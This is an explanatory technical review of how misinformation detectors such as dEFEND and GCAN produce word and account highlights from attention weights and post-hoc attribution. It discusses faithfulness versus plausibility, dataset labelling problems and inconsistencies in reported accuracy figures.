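# Explaining misinformation classifiers by highlighting influential words and spreading accounts

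## What these classifiers read and what a highlight is meant to show

A misinformation classifier, or detector, is a trained model that labels a social media post or news article, for example as "fake" or "true". Researchers build detectors because far more material circulates online than people could check by hand. *Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) sorts them into two types. Content-based detectors use an item's wording, tone and sometimes images. Propagation-based detectors use how the item spread, including who reshared it, when, and how those accounts are linked. Many detectors use both kinds of input.

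Most current detectors are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a post got its label by looking at the thousands of multiplications that produced it. Designers therefore often add highlights, which are a few words of the post, or a few of the accounts that spread it, that the system presents as the reason for the label.

### From a post to numbers

Lu and Li (2020), in *GCAN*, demonstrate their detector on a tweet that begins "breaking: ks patient at risk for ebola: in strict isolation" and then names a hospital in Kansas City. Their dataset labels the tweet "fake". The tweet comes with a list of the accounts that retweeted it, in order.

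The detector first turns each word into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (32 in Lu and Li's model) that training adjusts to help predict the label. The eighteen-word tweet becomes a table of eighteen vectors. A recurrent layer then processes the words in order and adds to each vector some information about the words before it, so the vector for "isolation" also includes information about "strict".

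Each retweeting account becomes a row of ten numbers. They cover

- the length of the account's self-description and of its screen name,
- how many accounts follow it, how many it follows, and how many posts it has written,
- the time since its first post,
- whether it is verified and whether it allows location sharing,
- the delay between the original tweet and the retweet, and the number of retweet steps between them.

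Lu and Li designed the detector to work without comments, so nothing in the row records what the account's owner thought of the story. They also keep only the first 40 retweeters. Stories in their Twitter15 data average 292 retweets, so most of the accounts that spread a typical story are left out of the input and cannot be highlighted.

The remaining input is the propagation graph, the network through which the item spread. *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) defines it as a tree $T(r) = \langle V, E \rangle$ whose root $r$ is the source tweet. Each node $v$ in $V$ is one post, stored as a triple $(u_v, c_v, t_v)$ containing the attributes of the user who wrote it, its text, and the time since the source tweet. $E$ contains a link from one post to another when the second directly answers or retweets the first.

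The true links between accounts are often missing, so designers construct substitutes. Lu and Li connect every pair of their 40 accounts, which gives 780 links, and weight each link by how similar the two accounts' features are. A link may therefore be a recorded reply in one detector's graph and a resemblance between two profiles in another's. Anyone looking at a highlighted spreading path needs to know which kind of link it shows.

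### Attention weights and graph updates

The detector now holds one vector per word and needs a single vector to hand to its final layers. It could take the plain average, but then "in" would count as much as "ebola". An attention mechanism takes a weighted average instead. It computes a score $e_i$ for each word from parameters learned in training, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the word vectors $s_i$ in those proportions:

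$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad \hat{s} = \sum_i a_i s_i$$

Suppose the post had only three words, "breaking", "strict" and "city", with scores 2, 1 and 0 and toy vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the attention weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted sum of the vectors is (0.76, 0.33). A highlight built on these weights would colour "breaking" most strongly.

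The weights are shares that always add up to one, so some word ranks highest even in a post where no word mattered much. A weight also doesn't show which label a word favours. The 0.67 sets how much of the vector for "breaking" enters the sum, and the later layers determine whether that pushes the label towards "fake" or "true". In *GCAN*, the weights over words and the weights over accounts each depend on both sets of inputs (co-attention). *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) does the same with the sentences of an article and the comments under it.

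A graph neural network (GNN) processes the graph by starting with one vector per account, for instance the ten features above, and updating all of them in rounds. In each round, the network computes a weighted sum of each account's neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, and sets negative numbers to zero. This is written $H' = \rho(\tilde{A} H W)$, where $H$ stacks the account vectors, $\tilde{A}$ holds the link weights (scaled so that heavily linked accounts do not dominate), $W$ is the learned matrix and $\rho$ sets negatives to zero. After one round an account's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. Account highlights are therefore harder to interpret than they look, because an account with an unremarkable profile can end up with an unusual vector, and a highlight on it may reflect the accounts around it.

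### The labelled collections

A detector learns from labelled items, so what "fake" means in its output depends on who labelled them and how. Five collections of these items come up often.

| Dataset | One item | Source of the labels | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | A tweet with its retweets and replies | Debunking websites, event by event | 1,490 |
| Twitter16 | A tweet with its retweets and replies | Debunking websites, event by event | 818 |
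| PHEME | A tweet with its replies | Journalists | 6,425 on nine events; 5,802 in the common five-event version |
| Weibo | A post with its reposts and comments | The platform's complaints centre | 4,664 |
| FakeNewsNet | A news article with the tweets that share it | Fact-checking sites and one trusted outlet | 23,196 |

For Twitter15 and Twitter16, Ma and colleagues kept only widely shared tweets and sorted them into four classes of similar size: true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour. They labelled each tweet with the verdict that a site such as Snopes had given on the whole event, swapping "true" and "false" when the tweet denied the story. Lu and Li use only the true and false classes, which leaves 742 tweets from Twitter15 and 412 from Twitter16.

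Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues introduced PHEME in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2016). Journalists on their team followed nine news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash, and marked highly retweeted tweets as rumour or non-rumour. They then recorded whether each rumour proved true, proved false or stayed unverified. A rumour here is a circulating story that nobody has yet confirmed, whether or not it is true. *ISBC* (2026) counts 1,972 rumours in the five-event version, of which 1,008 proved true and 393 false. Some detectors still learn only the split between rumour and non-rumour on PHEME, as in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026). Going by that training data, a claim that such a detector labels "rumour" is more likely to be true than false.

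The Weibo set, named after the Chinese microblogging platform, comes from Ma, Gao and colleagues' *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Its 2,313 rumours come from a centre where users report suspicious posts and the platform checks them, as *Identifying and Characterizing Active Citizens who Refute Misinformation in Social Media* (2022) describes. The 2,351 non-rumours come from ordinary threads, according to the survey *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018). Weibo items average about 800 replies, against about 50 in the two Twitter sets, according to *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer* (2026). A highlight of five accounts or replies therefore covers a far smaller part of what the detector could have used on Weibo.

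Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, collected whole articles. The political part has 432 fake and 624 real articles, labelled using verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The celebrity part has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real ones. Its fake stories scored below 5 out of 10 on the site GossipCop. Nearly 90% of GossipCop's stories scored that low, so the researchers took articles from the entertainment outlet E! Online and counted them all as real. Such labels leave patterns unrelated to truth, and Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found that detectors relied heavily on patterns of this kind in Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME.

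### Plausible, faithful, true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. People easily confuse the two when they call an explanation good.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case in which highlights help users without being faithful to the model. A system colours parts of the input to explain each prediction. It colours random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the coloured words sensible and the coloured punctuation silly, so they trust the model at the right moments and make better decisions. Yet the highlights on correct predictions, though plausible, are entirely unfaithful, because they have no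 connection to anything the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore refuse to accept better user performance as evidence of faithfulness.

A faithful highlight can also look like nonsense to a reader. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted meaningless tokens in part of the training data of text classifiers and made those tokens determine the label. On test items containing the tokens, these classifiers scored above 99%, while classifiers trained without the planted data scored 50%, the level of chance. A faithful highlight would therefore have to mark the meaningless tokens, but some of the most popular highlighting methods did poorly at finding them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also modified datasets so that they knew the right answer in advance, and reported several deficiencies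 in the methods they tested, including attention.

Outside such planted cases, nobody knows the correct explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and can capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful a highlight is, and for which inputs.

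Whether the post's claim is false is another separate question, as the Ebola tweet shows. Lu and Li's detector labelled the tweet "fake", as the dataset did, and put its strongest attention on "breaking" and "strict". They comment that this fits the common finding that fake news tends to use dramatic words, which makes the highlight plausible. But the city's public radio station covered what is almost certainly the same case in October 2014. KCUR's *KU Hospital* (2014) described a patient whom the University of Kansas Hospital had isolated and rated at "low to moderate risk" of Ebola. A day later Margolies (2014), in a follow-up also headed *KU Hospital*, reported that preliminary tests were negative and described the man's treatment as "strict isolation". The tweet was therefore right that a patient was at risk and in isolation, and "strict", which the detector highlighted as a sign of fakery,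 was a plain description of what the hospital did. The dataset's label looks wrong, perhaps because the tweet inherited a verdict on some broader Ebola story.

A perfectly faithful highlight would have shown what led the detector to label the accurate tweet "fake", but it would not have revealed that the label was wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that likewise distinguishes describing how a model decides from giving a sound argument for the right answer.

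### Who looks at a highlight

Developers use highlights to check whether the detector relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on truth, such as the name of one much-discussed celebrity. Only faithfulness matters here, and a sensible-looking highlight that hides the shortcut is worse than none. Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on one film review containing the name "eastwood". One method ranked the name as the most important word, two ranked it last and one put it in the middle, so a developer who suspected the model of relying on names could not have told from these rankings whether it did.

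A platform moderator with a queue of suspected posts must decide which to remove, label or leave alone. *RumorLens* (2022), a tool for examining suspected rumours on Weibo, includes features of the users, the content, the topic and the spread, on the advice of platform administrators. Highlighting both words and accounts could direct a moderator's attention to the same features. Lu and Li also intend the highlights to help platforms or government agencies inspect suspicious users. This use calls for some caution because, given the ten features their detector takes for each account, a highlighted account may simply be new, small and unverified.

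Fact-checkers have to publish a verdict and defend it. Cao and colleagues write that fact-checkers, journalists and policymakers need interpretable evidence to justify their decisions. A highlight can help a fact-checker choose what to check if it falls on a sentence that makes a checkable claim. A highlight on the word "breaking" gives them nothing to look up, and the weight a model gives a phrase is not evidence that the phrase is false.

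An ordinary reader sees a label next to a post and has to decide whether to believe the label and perhaps whether to share the post. Designers can show this reader reasons drawn from the text, the spreading accounts or both, and *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) compares these three options. Readers can't inspect the model, so they can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, and a plausible explanation can mislead them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which deals with explanations that language models write for their own answers, cites studies in which people often found the explanation persuasive even though the answer was wrong. A highlight is worth showing to these readers only if it makes their judgements more accurate, including when the detector is wrong.

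## Reading highlights from the model's own attention weights

Before it outputs a label, a detector with an attention mechanism gives a weight to every word, comment or account in its input. Designers can therefore get highlights with almost no extra computation by sorting the inputs by weight and showing the top few. Later systems copy the pattern set by two detectors. In 2019 Shu and colleagues built dEFEND, which ranks the sentences of a news article and the comments people wrote about it. In 2020 Lu and Li built GCAN, which applies nearly the same mechanism to the words of a tweet and the accounts that retweeted it.

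### How dEFEND ranks sentences and comments

dEFEND takes an article with $N$ sentences and $T$ comments. It outputs a label and two ranked lists, one of sentences and one of comments.

To turn a sentence into a vector, a recurrent layer processes its words in both directions, so the state $h_t$ of each word includes information about the words on either side. An attention layer then scores each state against a learned vector $u_w$ and takes a weighted sum:

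$$u_t = \tanh(W_w h_t + b_w), \qquad \alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}(u_t^\top u_w), \qquad v = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

A second recurrent layer processes the sentence vectors in both directions and outputs the final vectors $s_1, \dots, s_N$, which include information about neighbouring sentences. Comments are short, so they go through only the word-level step, which computes each comment vector $c_j$ from that comment's words alone.

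The co-attention step compares every comment with every sentence. With the sentence vectors as the columns of a matrix $S$ and the comment vectors as the columns of $C$, the detector computes an affinity matrix

$$F = \tanh(C^\top W_l S)$$

which has one row per comment and one column per sentence. The matrix $W_l$ comes from training, and each entry of $F$ lies between −1 and 1. The detector uses $F$ to mix information about the comments into the scores of the sentences, and the reverse:

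$$H^s = \tanh(W_s S + (W_c C)F), \qquad H^c = \tanh(W_c C + (W_s S)F^\top)$$

$$a^s = \mathrm{softmax}(w_{hs}^\top H^s), \qquad a^c = \mathrm{softmax}(w_{hc}^\top H^c)$$

Column $i$ of $(W_c C)F$ is a sum over all the comments, each multiplied by its affinity with sentence $i$. A sentence's weight in $a^s$ can therefore rise or fall because of what people wrote underneath the article. Finally, the detector takes the two weighted sums and computes the label from them:

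$$\hat{s} = \sum_i a^s_i s_i, \qquad \hat{c} = \sum_j a^c_j c_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}([\hat{s}, \hat{c}]W_f + b_f)$$

Sorting the sentences by $a^s$ and the comments by $a^c$ gives the two lists.

Training rewards only correct labels, so it gives the detector no examples of good explanations. Shu and colleagues argue that sentences and comments that explain well should also help detection, so attention will give more weight to them. But the lists depend on the converse, that whatever helps detection also explains well, which is much less obvious. A comment could help detection because of its slang or punctuation.

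Shu and colleagues tested dEFEND on the FakeNewsNet articles that had at least three comments, 415 from PolitiFact and 5,816 from GossipCop. Its accuracy, averaged over five random splits, was 90.4% on PolitiFact and 80.8% on GossipCop. The best of the seven other detectors reached 84.6% and 77.2%, and always guessing the larger class would give about 65% and 62%. Accuracy fell when they removed the article text, the comments or the co-attention step, so all three help on average, but this doesn't show that any particular highlighted comment affected its article's label.

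### From small gaps to a ranked list

Shu and colleagues print the weights for one fake article, in which an Iranian cleric claims that the Obama administration granted US citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. They show four of its comments:

| Comment, in summary | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| The president has no power to grant citizenship, which would take an act of Congress | 0.0160 |
| Aren't graft and payoffs an offence, even for an ex-president? | 0.0086 |
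| "Walkaway from their" (a fragment) | 0.0080 |
| This is frightening, and where will it end? | 0.0051 |

They present the case as a success because the comment about Congress ranks first and the unrelated fragment ranks below the comment about graft. But the fragment ranks above the last comment, which at least responds to the article. The comments about graft and about fear both seem to take the story as true, so they would puzzle a reader who saw them as reasons for the label "fake".

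The four weights add up to 0.0377. Since all the comment weights for an article sum to one, more than 96% of the attention went to comments outside the table. Softmax also makes it easy to recover how far apart two scores were, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = \exp(e_i - e_j)$$

The comment about graft scored $\ln(0.0086/0.0080)$, or about 0.07, higher than the fragment. In the three-word example in the previous section, neighbouring scores differed by 1. Retraining the detector from a different random start might well reverse a gap this small, yet in a ranked list it looks the same as the much larger gap between first and second place.

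A designer could show this by printing each weight next to the weight each input would get if all inputs counted equally. PolitiFact articles in this experiment average 217 comments, so an equal weight would be 0.0046. The comment about Congress got about three and a half times that much, and the last comment got barely more than that.

### How Shu and colleagues judged the lists

Shu and colleagues compared dEFEND's ranking of sentences with one from ClaimBuster, a model that scores how much a sentence deserves checking. ClaimBuster was trained on tens of thousands of human-labelled sentences from general election debates. They measured agreement with mean average precision, which rises as the top five or ten sentences in one ranking include more of the other's top sentences and place them higher. dEFEND's ranking agreed with ClaimBuster's more than a random order or the ranking from an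 older attention-based detector did. On PolitiFact, the score passed 0.8 when a highlight on a sentence next to ClaimBuster's choice also counted as a match.

US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared lists of comments for 50 fake articles. For each article, three workers saw the top five comments from dEFEND and the top five from HPA-BLSTM, an earlier detector that reads only comments, and each worker chose the better list. Workers preferred dEFEND's list in 98 of the 150 choices, and it won the majority vote on 32 of the 50 articles. If the two methods' lists were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would still occur about one time in fifteen.

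The workers also rated every comment from 0 to 4 for how well it explained the article. Shu and colleagues summarised the ratings with NDCG, a score that reaches 1 when the best-rated comments come first. dEFEND averaged 0.71 to HPA-BLSTM's 0.55 and scored higher on 38 of the 50 articles. This is decent evidence that people find the comments dEFEND ranks highly more relevant, though part of its advantage may come from HPA-BLSTM ranking comments without using the article they respond to.

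Neither comparison tests faithfulness. ClaimBuster's scores would be the same whatever dEFEND had learned, and the workers judged whether a comment explained the article without knowing how the detector used it. They might have rated comments just as highly if a simple search for comments disputing the article had picked them. To test faithfulness, Shu and colleagues would have had to change or delete the highlighted comments and see whether dEFEND's label changed.

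### How GCAN combines words and accounts

GCAN takes as input the words of the tweet and ten numbers for each of the first 40 retweeters. When a tweet has fewer than 40, Lu and Li fill the list by repeating accounts at random. A repeated account can have its attention split between several positions, so anyone highlighting accounts needs to add up each account's weights.

The word encoder turns the input words $E$ into vectors and passes them through a recurrent layer, here a type called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), that runs from left to right only:

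$$V = \tanh(W_w E + b_w), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{GRU}(v_t)$$

GCAN encodes the retweeters in three separate ways. Writing $x_t$ for the ten numbers of the account in position $t$, one GRU processes the accounts in retweet order, and the detector takes a plain average of its 40 states:

$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(x_t), \qquad h = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{t=1}^{40} h_t$$

A convolutional layer slides along the same sequence and turns every three consecutive accounts into one vector, which gives 38 overlapping windows:

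$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_f \cdot X_{t:t+2} + b_f), \qquad t = 1, \dots, 38$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The third encoder is the graph neural network from the previous section, which runs two rounds of updates and produces one vector $g_j$ per account.

GCAN then runs co-attention twice, and for this reason Lu and Li call it "dual". One run pairs the word states $S$ with the graph vectors $G$:

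$$F = \tanh(S^\top W_{sg} G)$$

$$H^s = \tanh(W_s S + (W_g G)F^\top), \qquad H^g = \tanh(W_g G + (W_s S)F)$$

Softmax turns these into weights over words and accounts, as in dEFEND, and the weighted sums are $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{g}$. The other run repeats the calculation with the 38 window vectors in place of $G$ and its own learned matrices. It produces $\hat{s}_2$ and $\hat{p}$. The final layers receive all of these, plus the average $h$, joined end to end:

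$$f = [\hat{s}_1, \hat{g}, \hat{s}_2, \hat{p}, h], \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{ReLU}(fW + b))$$

Lu and Li trained on 70% of the tweets, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They report 87.7% accuracy on Twitter15 and 90.8% on Twitter16. The best competing detectors in their table reached 73.8% and 75.8%.

The reported Twitter16 accuracy doesn't fit the other numbers in the same row. Precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, is 0.759, and recall, the share of items of a class that the detector finds, is 0.763. The two classes are nearly equal in size, with 205 true and 207 fake tweets, so those values imply an accuracy of about 76%, 15 percentage points below the reported figure. Random splits make the classes slightly uneven, but not enough to explain the gap. On Twitter15 the same calculation gives about 83%, five points below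 the reported figure. Several competing detectors have similar mismatches, so the problem may lie in how Lu and Li computed accuracy or the other measures.

### GCAN's case studies

Lu and Li asked whether GCAN can produce a "convincing explanation", which is a question about plausibility. They answered it with a handful of examples and no outside judges. Besides the Ebola tweet, they show the word weights for a tweet labelled true, which reports that Michael Brown had no criminal record. GCAN gave the most weight to "confirmed" and "irrelevant" in that tweet. Lu and Li interpret these as the vocabulary of fact-checked news, although "irrelevant" expresses the opinion of the person who retweeted the report.

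To highlight accounts, they plot the attention weights along the retweet sequence for three fake and three true tweets picked at random. From these six plots they conclude that anyone judging a story should look first at the users who retweeted it early. In another example, they describe the highlighted accounts as unverified and newer, with shorter self-descriptions and fewer retweet steps from the source. They add that these users attend mostly to the words "breaking" and "pipeline".

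This last description could mislead a moderator. The retweeters wrote nothing, and GCAN has no data on which words they noticed. The link between an account and the word "breaking" comes from the affinity matrix, which was trained to predict labels from profile numbers and text. Telling a moderator that a user focuses on "breaking" would attribute an interest to a real person because of a short biography and a low follower count.

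### Parts of GCAN that the display omits

Lu and Li draw their highlights only from the co-attention between words and windows. Comparing that display with the five parts of $f$ shows how much of the calculation it covers:

| Part of $f$ | What it combines | In the display? |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat{s}_1$ | Word states, weighted jointly with the account graph | No |
| $\hat{g}$ | Graph vectors of the accounts | No |
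| $\hat{s}_2$ | Word states, weighted jointly with the windows | Yes, as word highlights |
| $\hat{p}$ | Windows of three consecutive retweeters | Yes, as account highlights |
| $h$ | Plain average over the whole retweet sequence | No, and it has no attention weights |

Each of the five parts contains 32 numbers, so the two behind the highlights account for 64 of the 160 numbers that enter the final layers. The matrix $W$ could give most of the influence to the other 96. Suppose, with invented figures, that the five parts add 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 1.3 to the score for "fake". The two parts behind the highlights supply only 0.4 of the total of 2.0. The highlighted words and accounts would look the same if those two parts had supplied nearly all of it.

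Lu and Li say they left out the graph branch because people can't interpret the features it learns. The graph's structure supports this, since every account is a neighbour of every other, and after one round of updates each vector already blends the features of all 40. If the profiles were all equally similar, each account would receive almost the same average and the 40 vectors would be nearly identical. A weight on one of these vectors is very weak evidence about the account in that position. The branch still affects the label, since removing the graph lowered the reported accuracy from 87.7% to 86.4% on Twitter15 and from 90.8% to 79.4% on Twitter16.

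Omitting the average $h$ is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know which accounts influenced the label. Lu and Li deliberately kept $h$ out of co-attention so that the sequence of profiles would count separately. An account with almost no attention can therefore still influence the label through $h$. The recurrent layer also gives early retweeters more opportunity to influence $h$, since the first retweeter's profile can affect all 40 states in the average and the last retweeter's can affect only one.

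Each displayed account weight covers a window of three consecutive retweeters rather than a single account. The weight on window 23, for example, covers retweeters 23, 24 and 25, and the filter may have responded to one of them or to a combination, such as a new account between two old ones. Most accounts fall in three windows, while the first and the last fall in only one. Lu and Li don't explain how they turned 38 window weights into highlights on individual users. A similar display could avoid suggesting false precision by highlighting all three accounts in a window.

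Word highlights have a similar problem, because each state carries over information from earlier words. In the Ebola tweet, "breaking" comes first, so its state contains information about only that word. "Strict" is the ninth word, so a heavy weight on its state may reflect "patient at risk for ebola" as much as "strict" itself.

dEFEND has fewer of these gaps. Its final layer receives only $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{c}$, and its two lists show the weights behind both, so no input can reach the label by a route without displayed weights. Its comment vectors don't blend neighbouring comments either, although its sentence vectors do blend neighbouring sentences. How well the weights track the influence of the inputs is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.

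### Detectors that kept the approach

Many later systems changed the encoders but still read highlights from attention. *MVAN* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2025) drops co-attention and uses one attention mechanism for words and another inside the graph network. It reports 92.3% accuracy on Twitter15 and 93.7% on Twitter16. Removing either attention mechanism alone lowered accuracy by only about one point, and removing the retweet information altogether lowered it by roughly three. MVAN's highlights therefore come from mechanisms that add little to its accuracy, and its account highlights concern an input that also adds little.

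Ni and colleagues support their explanations with word clouds and two tweets. They take the clouds to show that true news uses more certain and authoritative words. But the heavily weighted words for true news include "reportedly", which expresses doubt, and "hostages" and "Sugarhill", which seem to come from particular stories. They also repeat the advice to check early retweeters first, although in their fake news example the 24th retweeter received the most weight.

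One of their statistics also shows why readers need to know what a printed weight means. They report that 23.5% of the words in true Twitter16 tweets have an attention weight of 1. The tweets average about 13 words, and softmax weights within a tweet sum to one, so at most one word per tweet can have a weight of 1. Unless cleaning the text cut the true tweets to about four words each, the published values must be on a different scale.

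*GRACE* (Mamyrbayev, Turysbek and colleagues, 2025) stays much closer to GCAN, with a fully connected graph of retweeters, dual co-attention and highlighted words and users. Its explanations are supported by a single case study, which again highlights unverified, recently created accounts and the words "breaking" and "pipeline". The text gives an accuracy of 92.5% on Twitter16, slightly above GCAN, but the main results table and the table of results with parts removed both give 79.1% for the full model, which would be almost 12 points below GCAN.

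Abdullah, Zan and colleagues' *TGCN-HCA* uses co-attention to combine a graph that changes over time with text features from the language model GPT-2. They report accuracies of 95.7% on Twitter15 and 96.6% on Twitter16, using all four classes, and 98.9% on Weibo. They argue that co-attention makes the detector focus on relevant posts and wording, but they neither show nor test any highlights. Their confusion-matrix counts for the two Twitter sets, such as 109 true stories correctly identified on Twitter15, are identical to those Mamyrbayev and colleagues give for GRACE. Two detectors with different reported accuracies would be very unlikely to make exactly the same number of each kind of error.

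| Detector | Twitter15 accuracy | Twitter16 accuracy | Evidence offered for its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCAN (Lu and Li) | 87.7% | 90.8% | Case studies |
| MVAN (Ni and colleagues) | 92.3% | 93.7% | Word clouds and two tweets |
| GRACE (Mamyrbayev and colleagues) | 89.5% | 79.1% or 92.5% | One case study |
| TGCN-HCA (Abdullah and colleagues) | 95.7% (four classes) | 96.6% (four classes) | None |

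dEFEND has successors of its own. Khan, Alturki and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Detection of Fake News on Social Media Using Pyramidal Co-Attention Network*, rank sentences and comments with a new form of co-attention. They report gains over earlier detectors of 16.4% in NDCG and 22.1% in precision for the top comments. Those are the measures that Shu and colleagues used with their crowd workers, and a better score on them means a more sensible-looking list.

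*Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* (2023) adds descriptions of the people and things an article mentions, and beats dEFEND on GossipCop. It also reports that adding comments, descriptions or both to the article text changes the results only slightly, because most of the predictive information is in the article. A list of top comments would mostly explain a minor input in such a detector. *CogniDir* (2025), which deals with malicious comments, still uses both this network and dEFEND as comparison systems.

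Some designers have tried to make attention more selective. *Propagation Structure-Aware Graph Transformer for Robust and Interpretable Fake News Detection* (2024) criticises earlier detectors for treating everything in the propagation graph as relevant, and trains its attention to weaken or cut links between irrelevant users. This should help with accounts that receive weight only because attention weights must sum to one. It doesn't by itself guarantee that the remaining links determined the label.

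Other recent work explains labels with outside evidence. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) retrieves reports from the internet and has a language model write the explanation. Its tests exclude reports published after fact-checkers had verified the claim, since a real system wouldn't have them in time. A fact-checker can look up a cited report, but the written explanation may not match how the system reached the label.

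### Has anyone reproduced GCAN?

Independent reruns of GCAN on its original data are hard to find. On their code page, Lu and Li provide the program but withhold the account profiles they collected, citing privacy. Anyone repeating the experiment has to download the profiles again using the user IDs, but follower counts have since changed and some accounts have disappeared. Ni and colleagues recovered 92.8% of the profiles for Twitter15 and 94.6% for Twitter16. They filled each gap with the average profile of the other accounts that spread the same tweet, so their system can highlight an account based on other accounts' averaged features instead of its own.

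Most papers that compare themselves with GCAN copy its published numbers. Ni and colleagues say they did this, and the GCAN row in GRACE matches the original exactly. Abdullah and colleagues copied the numbers into the wrong columns. Their table lists GCAN's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on Twitter15 as its accuracy, and its recall and precision as F1 scores for separate classes. It also includes a score for unverified rumours, a class that Lu and Li left out of their experiments.

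*Towards Fine-Grained Reasoning for Fake News Detection* (2021) reports GCAN scores of 0.79 to 0.84 on PolitiFact and 0.74 to 0.80 on GossipCop, depending on the measure. Both datasets consist of news articles, so these scores can't confirm GCAN's results on tweets. Reruns of other detectors give some idea of what a check of those results might find. *FaKnow* (2024), a software library of published detectors, came within one or two percent of the original scores in most cases, but the accuracy of the SAFE detector on PolitiFact fell from 87.4% to 79.1%.

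GCAN's lead over its rivals is also in doubt, because other papers report much higher scores for those rivals. On Twitter15, Lu and Li give 59.2% for CRNN, a detector that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, while Ni and colleagues give 86.3%. For dEFEND, Lu and Li give 73.8% and Ni and colleagues give 87.2%. Both papers replaced dEFEND's comment input with user profiles, so neither tested it as designed. *Meet The Truth* (2021) also reports about 86% for dEFEND on two versions of PHEME. If the figure from Ni and colleagues is right, GCAN's advantage over dEFEND on Twitter15 falls from 14 points to half a point.

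## Scoring words after the prediction has been made

Post-hoc methods explain the predictions of a detector that has already been trained. They change the input, or measure how the output responds to it, and give each word or account an attribution score for its contribution to one prediction. These scores cover every route from input to output, including GCAN's plain average over retweeters, whereas attention weights cover only the routes that pass through an attention layer.

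The methods most used on text are leave-one-out deletion, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. They can disagree about the same prediction, and an invented detector small enough to compute by hand shows why. It has four inputs, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: the words "breaking" ($b$) and "strict" ($s$), and two retweeting accounts, $A$ and $B$. It adds them up into a score called a logit and converts the logit to a probability of "fake":

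$$z = -1.0 + 1.5b + 0.3s + 0.8A + 0.8B - 0.8AB, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The last term makes the two accounts redundant with each other. Either one raises the logit by 0.8, and the other then adds nothing. With all four inputs present, the logit is 1.6 and the probability is 0.832. With none present, the logit is −1.0 and the probability is 0.269. An explanation has to divide the logit difference of 2.6 among the four inputs.

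### Leave-one-out deletion

The simplest method deletes one input, runs the detector again and records the change:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $F(x)$ is the detector's score for the label and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the item without input $i$. Scoring all $d$ inputs of an item takes $d+1$ runs of the detector.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this to the words of film reviews. They measured the relative change in $S$, the negative log of the probability that the model gave the correct label, and averaged it over a set of examples $E$:

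$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{S(e, \neg w) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

The equation above matches the published scores, but the equation printed in the paper has the opposite sign. Negative scores mark words that pushed the model away from the correct label. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. Anyone adapting this method to a misinformation detector has to decide which label to track. When the detector is wrong, scores for the correct label show which words pushed it away from that label, and scores for the predicted label show which words supported the mistake.

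In the invented detector, deleting "breaking" lowers the logit by 1.5 and the probability to 0.525. Deleting "strict" lowers the logit by 0.3 and the probability to 0.786. Deleting only account A or only account B changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the logit by 0.8 and the probability to 0.690. Leave-one-out therefore gives both accounts a score of zero, and its four scores add up to 1.8 instead of 2.6. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the same failure with a two-input network whose output has reached its maximum.

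Li and colleagues also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision. In the invented detector, that set is "breaking" and "strict", and removing both lowers the probability to 0.450.

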